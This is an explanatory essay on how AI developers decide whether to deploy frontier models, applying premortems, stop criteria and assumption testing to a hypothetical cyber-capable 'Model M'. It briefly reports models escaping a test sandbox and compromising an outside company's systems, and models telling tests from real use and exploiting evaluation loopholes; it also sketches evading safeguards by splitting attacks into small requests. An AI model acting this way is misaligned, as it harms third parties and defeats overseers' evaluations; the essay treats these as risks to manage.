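# Premortems, stop criteria and assumption-first testing in decisions to deploy advanced AI

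## What a deployment decision is and how it goes wrong

A deployment decision is a developer's choice about whether anyone may use an AI model, who may use it, and on what terms. For most software this is a commercial decision, but for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) it is also a safety decision, because a model that can find security flaws for a bank can also find them for a thief. The people who decide usually have a launch date, have already spent a large sum, and have test results that do not settle the important question. Managers and medical researchers face similar decisions and have developed methods for making them. Three of these could carry over to AI: the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and explains why; the stop criterion, a result fixed in advance that ends or suspends a project; and assumption-first testing, an early,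 low-effort check of the belief on which the plan most depends.

Project managers call this kind of choice a go/no-go decision, though it has three possible answers: proceed, refuse, or proceed under stated conditions. Anthropic chose the third in June 2026, when it opened its model Claude Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards that automatically pass certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

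### Five decisions under one word

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployment" to mean releasing a system as a model, an application or a service. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of models that companies use internally, found that "deploy" can usually cover more than public or commercial release. The broader sense is more useful here because a company faces at least five separate choices, which differ mainly in how far the company can reverse them.

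A developer must first decide whether to continue training. It can stop a training run at any moment and delete the result, but it cannot undo what the model did before the halt. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A model can harm outsiders before it is released. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts internal cybersecurity tests in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a separate company. Stopping also has drawbacks. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for deployment, with the largest planned run still on hold. The security work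 of those weeks brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before they continue any such run at the frontier.

The next stage is internal use, when a company lets its own staff and automated systems work with the model. The company can withdraw the model in an afternoon, but it will have a harder time removing the code that the model wrote or the research that it steered. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that these internal choices shape what the company can later sell, yet face no public scrutiny. In 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* judged that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. That is no longer quite right, because in November 2026 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out different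 safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. But Ziosi and colleagues still found that outsiders know far less about how companies make internal decisions than external ones.

Limited access means opening the model to a chosen group. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with limited access on a hosted service, where the developer runs the model on its own servers and can update or shut down every copy with little disruption. Axios reported that Anthropic lifted some of the safeguards on Claude Mythos 5 and offered it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

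General access through the company's servers leaves the same controls in place but makes them more disruptive to use. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists five kinds of correction a developer can make after release: block particular users, limit how much anyone can ask of the model, remove capabilities, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. Other businesses may depend on the model by then, so O'Brien and colleagues want developers to arrange fallbacks for customers in advance. None of these corrections can retrieve what the model has already given users, such as working malware obtained by an attacker.

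Releasing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, permanently gives up control of it. Anyone can copy the file, run it on private machines and retrain it until it no longer refuses anything. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases one-directional because a company can open a closed model later but cannot reverse the decision. It concludes that warning levels in pre-release tests should be lower for an open model than for a hosted one. It does not conclude that companies should keep weights secret, and it describes the benefits of openness at length, including independent audits, safety research that needs direct access to the weights, and local use that keeps sensitive data on site.

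A developer may also lose the choice of how widely to release a model. Stability AI planned to offer hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, first and release the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) recounts that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. A company that relies on being able to reverse a limited release therefore also relies on its security to keep the weights from leaking.

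### False go and false stop

A developer can proceed when it should have stopped, which is a false go, or stop when it could safely have proceeded, which is a false stop. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem for governments, the "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, ineffective measures may become entrenched, but if they wait for conclusive data, society may stay exposed to serious harm.

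A false go can leave victims, but false stops are hard to identify because nobody can name the attacks that a withheld model would have prevented. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) offers a possible example from self-driving cars. A September 2023 comparison in San Francisco reported that Cruise's robotaxis had 94% fewer at-fault accidents than human ride-hail drivers. About a week later, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped, then pulled over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's permits, and General Motors took the cars off the road everywhere and gave up the business about a year later. If the statistics were sound, the shutdown may have led to more injuries than it prevented. The example is ambiguous, though, because California's order also accused Cruise of misrepresenting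 safety information, and a regulator has reason to stop a company it cannot believe, whatever the accident rate.

The outcome alone does not determine whether a decision was an error. A company that releases a model despite a one-in-ten danger has made a false go even if no harm follows. If harm follows a release that was based on good evidence that the danger was one in a million, the decision was not a false go.

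### Model M

In a hypothetical case, a company has trained Model M and must decide whether to make it generally available on its own servers. The model is very good at finding flaws in software, and the company fears that criminals will use it for a disastrous cyberattack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, classed a real model, Astra, as able to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step, given the right tools and access.

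Let B be the benefit of releasing Model M, 100 units, and L the loss if the disaster happens, 10,000 units. Let p be the probability that releasing the model brings the disaster about. If holding the model back counts as zero, then

expected value of release = B − pL = 100 − 10,000p

This equals zero when p = B/L = 1%. At a probability of 0.5%, the release gains 50 units on average; at 2%, it loses 100. (The formula assumes that the benefit arrives even if the disaster does. If the disaster wiped out the benefit, the break-even point would be 100/10,100, or 0.99%.) A release that ends in disaster leaves the world 9,900 units worse off than holding back would have, while holding back a harmless model forfeits only 100.

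So the decision depends on whether p is above or below 1%, and nobody can measure p that precisely. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1%, the company would need a track record of 299 comparable releases in a row without a disaster (0.99^299 is just under 0.05), but it has only one Model M. It could instead estimate p by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to a disaster. Suppose its experts put the chance at 50% that a capable criminal group makes a serious attempt, 20% that the group gets past the safeguards, 20% that the model then supplies what the group was missing, and 50% that defenders fail to contain the attack. The product is exactly 1%. But if each guess could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, p could be anywhere from about 0.06% to 16%, and the expected value of release anywhere from a gain of 94 units to a loss of 1,500.

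Better testing narrows the range less than one might hope. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities can escape notice before release. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model can also become more dangerous after release, when users find new tools and techniques to combine with it. For some risks, such as loss of control over an AI system, there is no relevant historical data, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single risk score can make such an uncertain estimate look precise. The arithmetic is still worth doing because it shows why "very unlikely" is not a good enough answer for the company, since a 2% risk is very unlikely but twice the break-even figure.

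B needs to be estimated as carefully as p. It is the difference between releasing now and what would happen otherwise, which is usually a later release rather than no release. If the company could release a safer Model M in three months, B is only the value of having the model three months earlier, which may still be large. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders of computer systems an advantage before attackers catch up, and a delay uses up part of that period.

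Rivals also affect B, and can raise or lower it. If a competitor is about to release an equally capable model, users and defenders will soon have one whatever the company does, so releasing Model M benefits the world less. The benefit to the company may grow, because it could lose customers if it doesn't release. O'Brien and colleagues see this as a danger for everyone, since firms that put safety first may fall behind firms that do not. The rival's model also affects p, which should count only the danger that Model M adds. Companies can easily abuse this reasoning, because each of them can tell itself that the others would cause the disaster anyway. The 100 units for Model M already account for delay and rivals.

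The decision also depends on whose gains and losses the company counts. Lehner and Yeo work through a made-up case of a clinic that uses AI to help read cancer scans. On their scale, the AI raises the expected value of the outcomes from 0.18 to 0.40. But once they include the blame that falls on the clinic when the AI leads a doctor into a mistake she would not have made alone, the expected value to the clinic drops to about 0.15, and the clinic does better to refuse a tool that helps its patients. With Model M, the bias is probably in the opposite direction, because the company collects the revenue and most of the damage from an attack falls on strangers. If the company counts only its own gains and losses, the calculation will then favour a false go.

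### Errors of judgement, and a method for each

The figures range from 0.06% to 16%, so decision-makers can find one that supports almost any decision. This is why their errors of judgement matter so much.

Overconfidence is being surer of one's beliefs than their accuracy warrants. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected thousands of forecasts from political experts and reported in 2005 that about 15% of the events they had given no chance of happening did happen. Experts this overconfident cannot reliably judge whether a probability is above or below a break-even point of 1%. Lehner and Yeo favour expected-value reasoning about deployment but discourage applying it by asking experts for their subjective probabilities.

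A related error is the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate the time, cost and risk of their own plans even when they know that similar plans have overrun. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 55.5. Even when they assumed everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted only 48.6 days. A team that expects to have Model M's safeguards ready by launch day is making the same kind of forecast.

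Escalation of commitment means investing more in a failing course of action because of what one has already invested. Barry Staw found in 1976 that business students gave more money to a failing company division when they had picked it themselves. By the time the company decides whether to deploy Model M, it has already paid for the training, and the executives making the decision may well have approved that spending.

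People also keep doubts to themselves. Groupthink is the tendency of a close-knit group to want agreement so much that it doesn't consider the alternatives honestly. The psychologist Irving Janis developed the idea in the 1970s from foreign-policy failures such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. Fear of the boss has much the same effect, even in groups that aren't close-knit. When Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a study published in 2003, 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior.

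The premortem addresses silence and overconfidence. The leader of the Model M team tells the members to imagine that a year has passed since release and that the release was a catastrophe. Each member then writes down, alone, how it happened. Psychologists use the term "prospective hindsight" for explaining a future event as if it had already happened. Because explaining the failure is the assigned task, members can voice doubts without seeming disloyal.

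Stop criteria, or kill criteria, address escalation of commitment. Before testing Model M, the company writes down which results would make it hold the release and who will act on them. The people writing the rule have not yet seen the result they will later want to explain away. Frontier safety frameworks, the rules that AI companies publish to link dangerous capabilities to safeguards, contain criteria of roughly this type.

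Assumption-first testing addresses the planning fallacy and overconfidence. The team lists what must be true for the release to be safe, identifies the belief whose failure would most change the decision, and tests that belief first, using little time or money. For Model M, it might be the belief that the safeguards will hold against a skilled and patient attacker. If the safeguards fail in the first week of testing, the company learns this before it has booked the launch, while its plans are still easy to change.

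## Running a premortem and what experiments show about it

Gary Klein, a cognitive psychologist, developed the premortem to get people to say what they already suspect. McDermott (2023), who learned the method from him, describes a class that Klein taught in 2022. Klein gave the audience time to read the agenda and asked for questions or comments, but nobody spoke. When he asked who had silently questioned the agenda, people raised their hands. They had noticed several things that could have made the class hard to follow. They had kept quiet even though the document was trivial and its author had invited criticism, and a team that has spent a year on an AI model has far stronger reasons to do the same.

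### The procedure

In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) describes an exercise that begins after the team has heard the plan. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone then spends a few minutes writing down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally leave out as impolitic. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason that nobody else has given, and they keep going round until every reason has been read out. After the session, the project manager looks through the combined list for ways to strengthen the plan.

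The leader of a premortem announces that the plan has failed and asks what went wrong, whereas an ordinary reviewer asks what might go wrong. According to the National Weather Service (NWS) summary of Klein's explanation in *The Pre-Mortem*, people who look for flaws while assuming that the plan will work restrict their own thinking without noticing. In Klein's 2003 version, the leader pretends to look into a crystal ball that shows a total and embarrassing disaster but not its cause, which the team has to supply.

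The silent writing stops the most talkative person from setting the direction. The strictest rules come from EFCOG, the association of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites. It reviewed 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* bans all talking during the writing, which can last 20 minutes, and tells the leader to move on when fewer than a fifth of the team are writing at the same time. It also explains that each person reads only one reason per turn because someone who reads out a whole list may leave the next person with nothing new to add.

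Klein's 2003 version allows three minutes for writing and takes about an hour in all. McDermott runs a premortem in less than 30 minutes. The Savannah River sessions averaged about three hours because the teams also worked out what to do about each risk. Three hours of a team's time is negligible for a decision on the scale of Model M, with 10,000 units at stake, so the company has no reason to choose the shortest version.

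Sorting the list of risks is harder than making it. The 39 Savannah River sessions produced 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session and a maximum of 60 in one session, and no team can give 60 risks equal attention. EFCOG gives each person about three sticky notes to put on the risks that worry them most. Klein's 2003 version has the team deal with the two or three worst items immediately, schedule another meeting for the rest, and review the list every three or four months to see whether any of the problems are emerging. McDermott adds a second round of writing, in which each person spends two minutes on what they could do themselves to make the fiasco less likely.

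Klein describes a premortem that brought out both a problem and its solution. A team was planning to supply new algorithms to the military's air-campaign planners. A member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting wrote in the premortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers had already built a powerful shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. Klein reports that the team adopted the shortcut and the project was highly successful, although nobody can know whether the problem would have surfaced without the premortem.

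### Choices that change the result

The leader has to decide how much of the failure to describe. Klein leaves the cause open. If the leader of the Model M team announced that criminals had tricked the safeguards, the team would produce a dozen versions of that story and might never mention an employee who sold the weights. Saying only that the release was a catastrophe would elicit a wider range of stories, but vaguer ones. McDermott tells participants to go beyond answers such as "budget, time, or management". In an AI company, the equivalent answers would be "misuse" and "insufficient testing".

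The date stated in a premortem also affects the stories people tell about the failure. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a technology company that looked six months ahead. People who imagine the first week after a release will probably think of ways to get around the safeguards. A year gives users time to build better tools around the model, thieves time to steal it, and the company time to lose interest in monitoring. For Model M, the leader chose a year and could run a second, shorter round set one week after release.

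EFCOG recommends holding the premortem early, when people feel less guilty about naming risks that colleagues might take as criticism, and before the project has committed itself to anything irreversible. Gallop's dissertation on premortems, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, adds that a team that has not identified a risk has in effect accepted it. Plans for an AI model change as test results arrive, so one early session is not enough. *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018) proposes repeating the exercise at the halfway point, as a "midmortem", because earlier research found that project teams were unusually open to changing their methods then. Dickinson's only evidence for the midmortem itself is the opinions of 14 executive MBA students.

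Who attends matters because people can only write down what they know. EFCOG invites a representative of each part of the project and "wild cards", who are experienced people with no direct connection to it. Dickinson cites a 2014 study by Shamal Faily and colleagues in which people with no IT background readily contributed to a premortem on cybersecurity. The Model M team should therefore include the engineers who built the safeguards, the staff who would answer an alarm at night, and perhaps someone who defends a hospital's computers.

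Klein's participants read their reasons aloud under their own names. He argues that they feel valued for their intelligence when they spot a weakness that everybody else missed, and McKinsey Quarterly reports that team members have competed to raise the most worrying problem. In both versions the boss goes first, to show that candour is safe. That may not reassure an engineer whose reason is that the boss rushed the launch. The Uncertainty Project, which publishes guides to decision-making, suggests that teams can collect the reasons by survey. A survey can be anonymous, but nobody can ask an anonymous author what they meant. The company could collect anonymous reasons first, put them on the wall, and then hold the spoken round.

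Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used premortems on US national security strategy, ran theirs quietly in a trusted group and kept no written record. They feared that news of the exercise would leak to the press or Congress, and that some participants would use it to water down the plan or to delay it in a futile attempt to remove all risk. An AI company has similar worries, since a list of catastrophes that it foresaw would interest journalists and opposing lawyers. But it needs a record more than secrecy, because otherwise nobody can later check whether it tested for the failures described in the premortem.

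A premortem that only imagines disaster after release also makes a false stop more likely. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026) reports on a pilot workshop in which experts looked for ways to misuse AI systems and then for ways to prevent that misuse. It warns that exercises focused only on risk can lead people to dismiss promising capabilities too early. The organisers found that groups engaged more fully with the misuse exercise when they knew from the start that a problem-solving stage would follow. Farnam Street describes a version in which one group explains a disaster and another explains a great success. Klein now teaches a "double-barreled" premortem. According to *The Power of Pre-mortems*, a course from his training company ShadowBox, it balances the risks of a plan against those of inaction. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) applies the same idea to forecasting by AI. Its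 prompt tells a language model that the consensus forecast was badly wrong and asks for one explanation in which the consensus was too high and another in which it was too low. For Model M, the leader would add a second announcement, in which the company held the model back and, a year later, criminals shut down a hospital network through a flaw that the model would have found for the network's defenders.

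The last choice is whether to forecast how likely each bad outcome is, which the Uncertainty Project offers as an optional step. The team needs to be clear about which probability it means. Because a premortem assumes failure, it naturally produces estimates of how likely each cause is if the release fails, but the decision depends on p, the probability that the release fails at all. The Model M team might agree that stolen weights would account for 40% of possible disasters, and that estimate could be right whether p is 0.1% or 10%. A long list of vivid stories doesn't show that failure is likely either, since the leader told everyone to assume it.

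### Five failure stories for Model M

The company holds its premortem before it has announced a launch date. After the leader announces the imagined failure, the first answers are short labels such as "jailbreak" and "weak security", so the leader asks everyone to rewrite them as stories that explain who did what and why nobody stopped them. After a reading round and a vote, the team keeps five stories.

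1. A criminal group opened dozens of accounts and divided its attack into small requests, each of which looked like ordinary bug-fixing. The safeguards judged every conversation separately and let them all through. The company turns this story into a test: it will pay outside experts to try the same trick before release.

2. The company's testers had given Model M only basic tools. Within a month of release, users had connected it to better ones, and it completed attacks that it had failed at in the laboratory. This becomes a stop criterion. If the model can break into a well-defended practice network without human help, using the best tools that the testers can build, the company will hold the release.

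3. An intruder used an employee's stolen password to copy the weights. The criminals then ran the model on their own machines, without any safeguards. The company responds with a safeguard of its own: nobody can move the weights without a second person's approval, and the system automatically cuts off any unusually large transfer.

4. Monitoring software flagged the attack on a Saturday night. The engineer on duty had no authority to shut the model down, several hospitals depended on it, and the executives argued until Monday. The safeguard here is a standing permission for the engineer on duty to suspend the service, along with a fallback for the hospitals so that using the permission does not put patients at risk.

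5. The outside experts asked for two more weeks to finish their tests. The company had already booked the launch event, so it released the model on schedule, and the report that described the hole arrived after the attack. The company writes another stop criterion: without a finished report there is no release.

These stories also improve the earlier estimate of p, which multiplied four guesses to get exactly 1%. The first story concerns the guess that a criminal group has a 20% chance of getting past the safeguards. If the outside experts' results raise that figure to 50%, p rises to 2.5% and the expected value of release falls from zero to a loss of 150 units. The third story shows that the estimate left out a route to disaster. A group that has stolen the weights does not need to get past the safeguards at all, so in that case the product is 50% × 20% × 50%, or 5%. If the chance of theft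 is 10%, then

p = 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%

and releasing the model loses 40 units on average. The 10% is another guess, of course. But the company had been treating it as zero without ever deciding to.

The fifth story describes how the company could end up relying on all four guesses without having checked any.

### Where the 30% figure comes from

Articles about premortems often include the claim that prospective hindsight makes people 30% better at identifying why things will happen. The source is a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, who asked people to explain events under different assumptions about when the events happened and whether they were certain. People gave about 30% more reasons when they took the outcome as certain than when it was only possible, and more of the reasons described particular events. Collins points out in *The premortem* that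 Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

In a 2007 article, Klein changed the finding from a count of reasons to a measure of accuracy, writing that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Later writers adapted this sentence. EFCOG tells nuclear contractors that the technique increases the ability to identify risks by up to 30%. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) repeats the figure for people who build AI systems, citing both the 1989 paper and Klein. Both omit "correctly", but a reader would still take them to mean that the technique makes people better at seeing what will go wrong.

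If a team lists ten reasons in an ordinary review and thirteen in a premortem, the extra three may include the one that would have made the project fail, or they may all be padding from people who had been told to keep writing. The 1989 result also supports a narrower claim than the name "prospective hindsight" suggests, because the effect came from certainty about the outcome rather than from imagining the future. That is a reason to keep the leader's flat announcement that the project has failed, even if the crystal ball seems silly.

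### What the experiments measured

There is little research on the premortem, despite its popularity. Dickinson found 278,000 search results for it in March 2018 but only a handful of experiments. The 2015 paper *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure* discussed the premortem as a possible remedy for overconfidence but reported finding no empirical evidence that it worked, although the best-known experiment had appeared five years earlier.

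In that experiment, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 students to evaluate a university's plan for an outbreak of H1N1 flu. They assigned the students to five conditions: a premortem, a list of pros and cons, a list of cons only, a general critique, or a control group. According to Collins, the premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. The students then proposed solutions, after which confidence recovered most in the premortem group. The premortem students may have found real problems and fixed them, or proposing solutions may have made them feel better. Because the university never carried out the plan, the results on confidence can't show which explanation is right.

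A later, smaller experiment at Michigan Technological University, where Veinott now works, found the same effect. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott asked 53 students to evaluate a plan that gave everyone at their university five days to change their email password after a possible security breach. Some imagined that the plan had failed completely, some imagined that it had succeeded completely, and a control group did an unrelated task. Only the premortem group's change in confidence differed from the control group's. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the premortem alone or in groups made no significant difference to confidence. With so few participants, that experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

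Other experiments tested the reasons people produced. Dickinson reports that Ken Trotman, Roger Simnett and Amna Khalifa asked 111 auditors from a large accounting firm to identify ways a client might commit fraud, and that those who used a premortem found more risks, and higher-quality ones, than those who brainstormed. Audit fraud resembles the AI problem more closely than a password change does, since fraud and the AI problem both involve an opponent trying not to be noticed.

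Gallop's study was the most thorough test of quality. It randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either premortems or brainstorming. Every team then had 45 minutes to identify risks in the same scenario and recommend changes. The scenario was a plan to fit a torpedo with a fuse that goes off near its target instead of on contact. Senior academics scored the results without knowing which method had produced them. An idea counted as a "quality" risk if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams found more quality risks and suggested better changes to the plan.

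The scenario came from a real project, so Gallop could also compare the risks the teams listed with what had happened. The premortem teams were better at finding the "black swans", unlikely and very damaging problems that the original planners had missed. This is the best evidence that a premortem produces correct reasons as well as many of them, but it comes from a single scenario. Because team members influence one another, the meaningful sample size is about 20 teams rather than 101 people.

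Only one of the experiments compared how well people carried out their plans. At Michigan Tech, 52 Army cadets worked in teams on six timed field exercises, using a premortem for half of them and the standard military method of checking a plan for the other half. When teams used the premortem, they committed fewer fouls and were less likely to fixate on one approach, and they took no longer to plan or finish. Fixation is similar to escalation of commitment, which is a problem in deployment decisions. But the cadets could see within minutes whether an approach was failing, whereas an AI company may wait months to find out.

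Records from real projects are encouraging but hard to interpret. At Savannah River, 313 of the 425 risks (74%) that teams carried into their official project registers came from premortems. But those teams held the premortem first, so later reviews could only add risks it had missed. About the same proportion of those added risks were serious, which suggests that the premortem had missed some important ones. In national security, Miller recalls a couple of dozen reviews of military concepts in which the reviewers always learned something new from a premortem. There was no comparison group, however, and people who spend an afternoon on a complicated plan will usually learn something new whatever method they use.

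*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) reports results less favorable to premortems. In three preregistered studies, 937 people predicted results in the NBA playoffs, 708 made predictions for fantasy football, and 615 set themselves health goals. A pilot with 85 people used word puzzles. After making a prediction or setting a goal, participants explained an imagined failure, explained an imagined success, reflected on the outcome without being told which it was, or did nothing, depending on their group. Each study used three of these four conditions. Participants could then try to improve their results, for instance by doing more research or changing their prediction.

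The premortem lowered confidence, as in the earlier studies, especially compared with imagining success. But people who imagined failure were also more likely to blame things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and they were no more likely than the others to do anything about it. Gandhi and her colleagues studied individuals thinking about their own performance, so a team that reads its reasons aloud might behave differently. Still, an AI company's staff could blame skilled criminals and reckless competitors and never mention their own deadline. The leader can guard against this by asking each person for at least one story in which the company itself made the decisive mistake, as in the fourth and fifth stories for Model M.

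Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, found a similar reluctance to act in real projects. They followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, that held premortems early in a year-long video game project. The teams came up with an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to prevent them. One of the main worries was that the games were too complex, with too many levels or branching storylines. Most teams proposed solutions, but few revised their plans to make the game simpler. They were much more willing to add precautions than to give up part of what they wanted to build. An AI company may likewise find it easier to add another safeguard to Model M than to postpone its deployment.

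Much of the favourable evidence comes from a few connected researchers. Klein invented the method, sells a course in it and helped to run the flu experiment. Veinott worked on that experiment and on the later Michigan Tech studies. This doesn't make the results wrong, but Gallop's and Trotman's studies, and Gandhi's less favourable ones, deserve extra weight because they came from outside this group.

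### Other ways to criticise a plan

The simplest alternative to a premortem is to list the reasons against a plan. The flu experiment suggests that a premortem reduces confidence more than a list of cons does, although both ask people to look for problems. Two other experiments made a more demanding comparison, between a premortem and imagining the worst case. In the first, 72 people at Michigan Tech evaluated plans for an engineering task, and those who used a premortem produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions to those who imagined a worst case. In the second, 82 people evaluated an unfamiliar plan, and the premortem produced more reasons. The two methods led to different kinds of reasons in both experiments, so a company that has time might sensibly do both.

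A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against the plan. In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan reported that groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations and examined their assumptions better than groups that simply sought consensus, but their members were less satisfied and less willing to accept the decision. A premortem asks everyone to criticize the plan at once, so no one is singled out as the critic. Its drawback is that no one is responsible for pressing an objection after the team replies. A devil's advocate can point out that the reply doesn't solve the problem, while in Klein's procedure the project manager takes the list away and decides what to do with it.

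Red teams are groups of outsiders who attack a plan or a system, and they have no loyalty to the project. According to the NWS summary, Klein objects that they use up resources and so rarely meet more than once. This objection is weaker for frontier AI, because a red team can try to break the safeguards, while people in a premortem can only imagine them failing. The two methods work well together, because the premortem can suggest what the red team should try.

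Training people to question their assumptions may be another option. Freeman and Cohen tested a method that taught Army officers to find the hidden assumptions in their reading of a battlefield and judge how reliable those assumptions were. Among 43 officers, those with the training gave more accurate arguments about an assessment than those without it. Unlike the 1989 study of prospective hindsight, this study measured accuracy, but the training took more effort than a half-hour meeting.

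Reference-class forecasting instead sets aside the details of the plan and starts from how similar past projects turned out. If comparable projects ran 40% over budget, the forecaster assumes that this one will too, unless there is strong evidence that it is different. This corrects for underestimating problems, which imagination alone may not do. When the students forecasting their thesis completion dates were asked to assume the worst, they pictured some trouble, but not enough.

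A reference class can provide the numbers that a premortem's stories lack, though it doesn't explain how a failure would happen. Model M has no good reference class for the disaster itself, but the company can find one for some of the steps that lead to it. It may know how often outside testers got past the safeguards on its earlier models, how long its staff usually take to respond to an alarm, and how many of its launches were delayed. Those records would improve the estimate of p more than inventing more failure stories would.

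### From lower confidence to better decisions

Experiments support the claim that premortems lower confidence and lead people to identify more reasons a plan might fail. The usual argument is that decisions therefore improve, but this holds only for people who were too confident to begin with.

Suppose that every team starts by putting the probability of disaster at 0.5%, and that a premortem makes them triple it to 1.5%. This moves them across Model M's break-even point of 1%, so they hold the model back. If the true probability is 2%, the premortem has prevented a false go and saved an expected 100 units. If the true probability is 0.5%, the team was right at the start, and the premortem has caused a false stop that costs 50 units. Let q be the share of teams that were overconfident. On average the premortem pays for itself when

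100q > 50(1 − q)

which means when q is more than a third. The research on overconfidence makes that plausible for executives with a launch date. It is less obvious for a safety team whose members took the job because they were worried about AI.

*On an effective and efficient method* measured the error in people's numerical estimates directly. Participants made a second estimate after questioning their first one in various ways. When they tried to answer from another person's perspective, the most confident people improved the most. When they used a "dialectical" method, which asks people to suppose that their first answer was wrong and consider why, confidence made no difference to how much they improved. The dialectical method is closer to a premortem, so even where overconfidence is the problem, supposing oneself wrong may not help overconfident people more than others.

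A premortem can also improve a decision by improving the plan, even if nobody's confidence changes. If the first Model M story leads to a test that finds a hole, and the company closes it, the model is safer however confident the team was before. This seems to be the stronger case for the method, and most of Klein's own examples are of this kind. The plan only improves if someone follows up on the stories, which is where the game developers fell short.

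Klein thinks that many people do premortems badly. In 2019 he wrote *Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid*, a paper about the misuse of premortems on Wall Street, with Paul Sonkin and Paul Johnson, both former investors and former finance professors. *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis*, Capital Allocators' interview with all three, describes the paper as a detailed guide to doing the exercise properly. Judging by Klein's description of the method, the easiest mistake is to ask what could go wrong, which turns the premortem back into the ordinary review it was meant to replace. In the NWS summary, he also complains that leaders often commission a review of problems while subtly signaling that it should find no "showstoppers".

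That complaint applies especially to deployment. Klein designed the premortem to strengthen plans that were going ahead. In the usual last step, the team works out how to fix each problem, but it doesn't have to consider whether to release at all. A company that wants help with a go/no-go decision has to add that question, for example by asking of each story, "If we learned that this was likely, and we couldn't fix it, would we still release?" Any story that gets a "no" needs a stop criterion.

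No published experiment appears to have measured whether premortems make go/no-go decisions more accurate. A suitable one would give teams the files of real projects, some that ended in disaster and some that went well, with the outcomes hidden. Half the teams would hold a premortem, and half would spend the same time on an ordinary review. Each team would then decide whether to proceed, and the researchers would count wrong decisions to proceed separately from wrong decisions to stop. Gallop's torpedo study came closest, but it used a single project in which the planners had missed something, so it could not show how often a premortem would stop a sound project.

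## Testing the weakest assumption first

In each failure story from a premortem, an assumption in the plan turns out to be false. In the first Model M story, the plan assumed that the safeguards would recognise an attack split into small requests. A company with a launch date cannot test every such assumption thoroughly, so it has to choose which one to test first and how much time to spend on that test.

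### Finding the assumptions that carry a plan

RAND, an American research institute, first developed a method for this for the military, called assumption-based planning. *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) traces many unwelcome surprises to an assumption that an organisation's leaders did not expect to fail or had forgotten they were making.

The method tests a finished plan in five steps, which Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* illustrates with a dinner for two on a restaurant's patio. First, the planner lists the plan's assumptions, such as that the guest is free on Friday and that the evening will be warm. Second, the planner picks out the assumptions that are both load-bearing (the plan depends heavily on them) and vulnerable (events could overturn them). The dinner always depends on the guest being free, but that assumption is much more vulnerable for a first date than for a spouse's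 birthday. Third, the planner chooses signposts for each of these assumptions, which are events that would show it is failing, such as a forecast of rain. Fourth, the planner takes shaping actions to make the assumption more likely to hold, such as booking the table. Fifth, the planner takes hedging actions to prepare for its failure, such as asking to borrow a neighbour's car in case their own breaks down.

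The Model M team assumes that an engineer will respond when the monitoring software raises an alarm. A signpost would be an alarm that nobody acknowledges within ten minutes. Putting a second engineer on duty would be a shaping action, and having the software suspend suspicious accounts automatically would be a hedge.

The dangerous assumptions are often the ones nobody has written down. Dewar recommends showing the list to an outsider with a note that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, so that the outsider can add any that seemed too obvious to mention. *Assumption-Based Planning by James A. Dewar* (2026), a blog post about Dewar's book, suggests searching the plan for the words "will" and "must". If the launch plan for Model M includes the sentence "the monitoring team will catch coordinated misuse", somebody has stated a guess as a fact.

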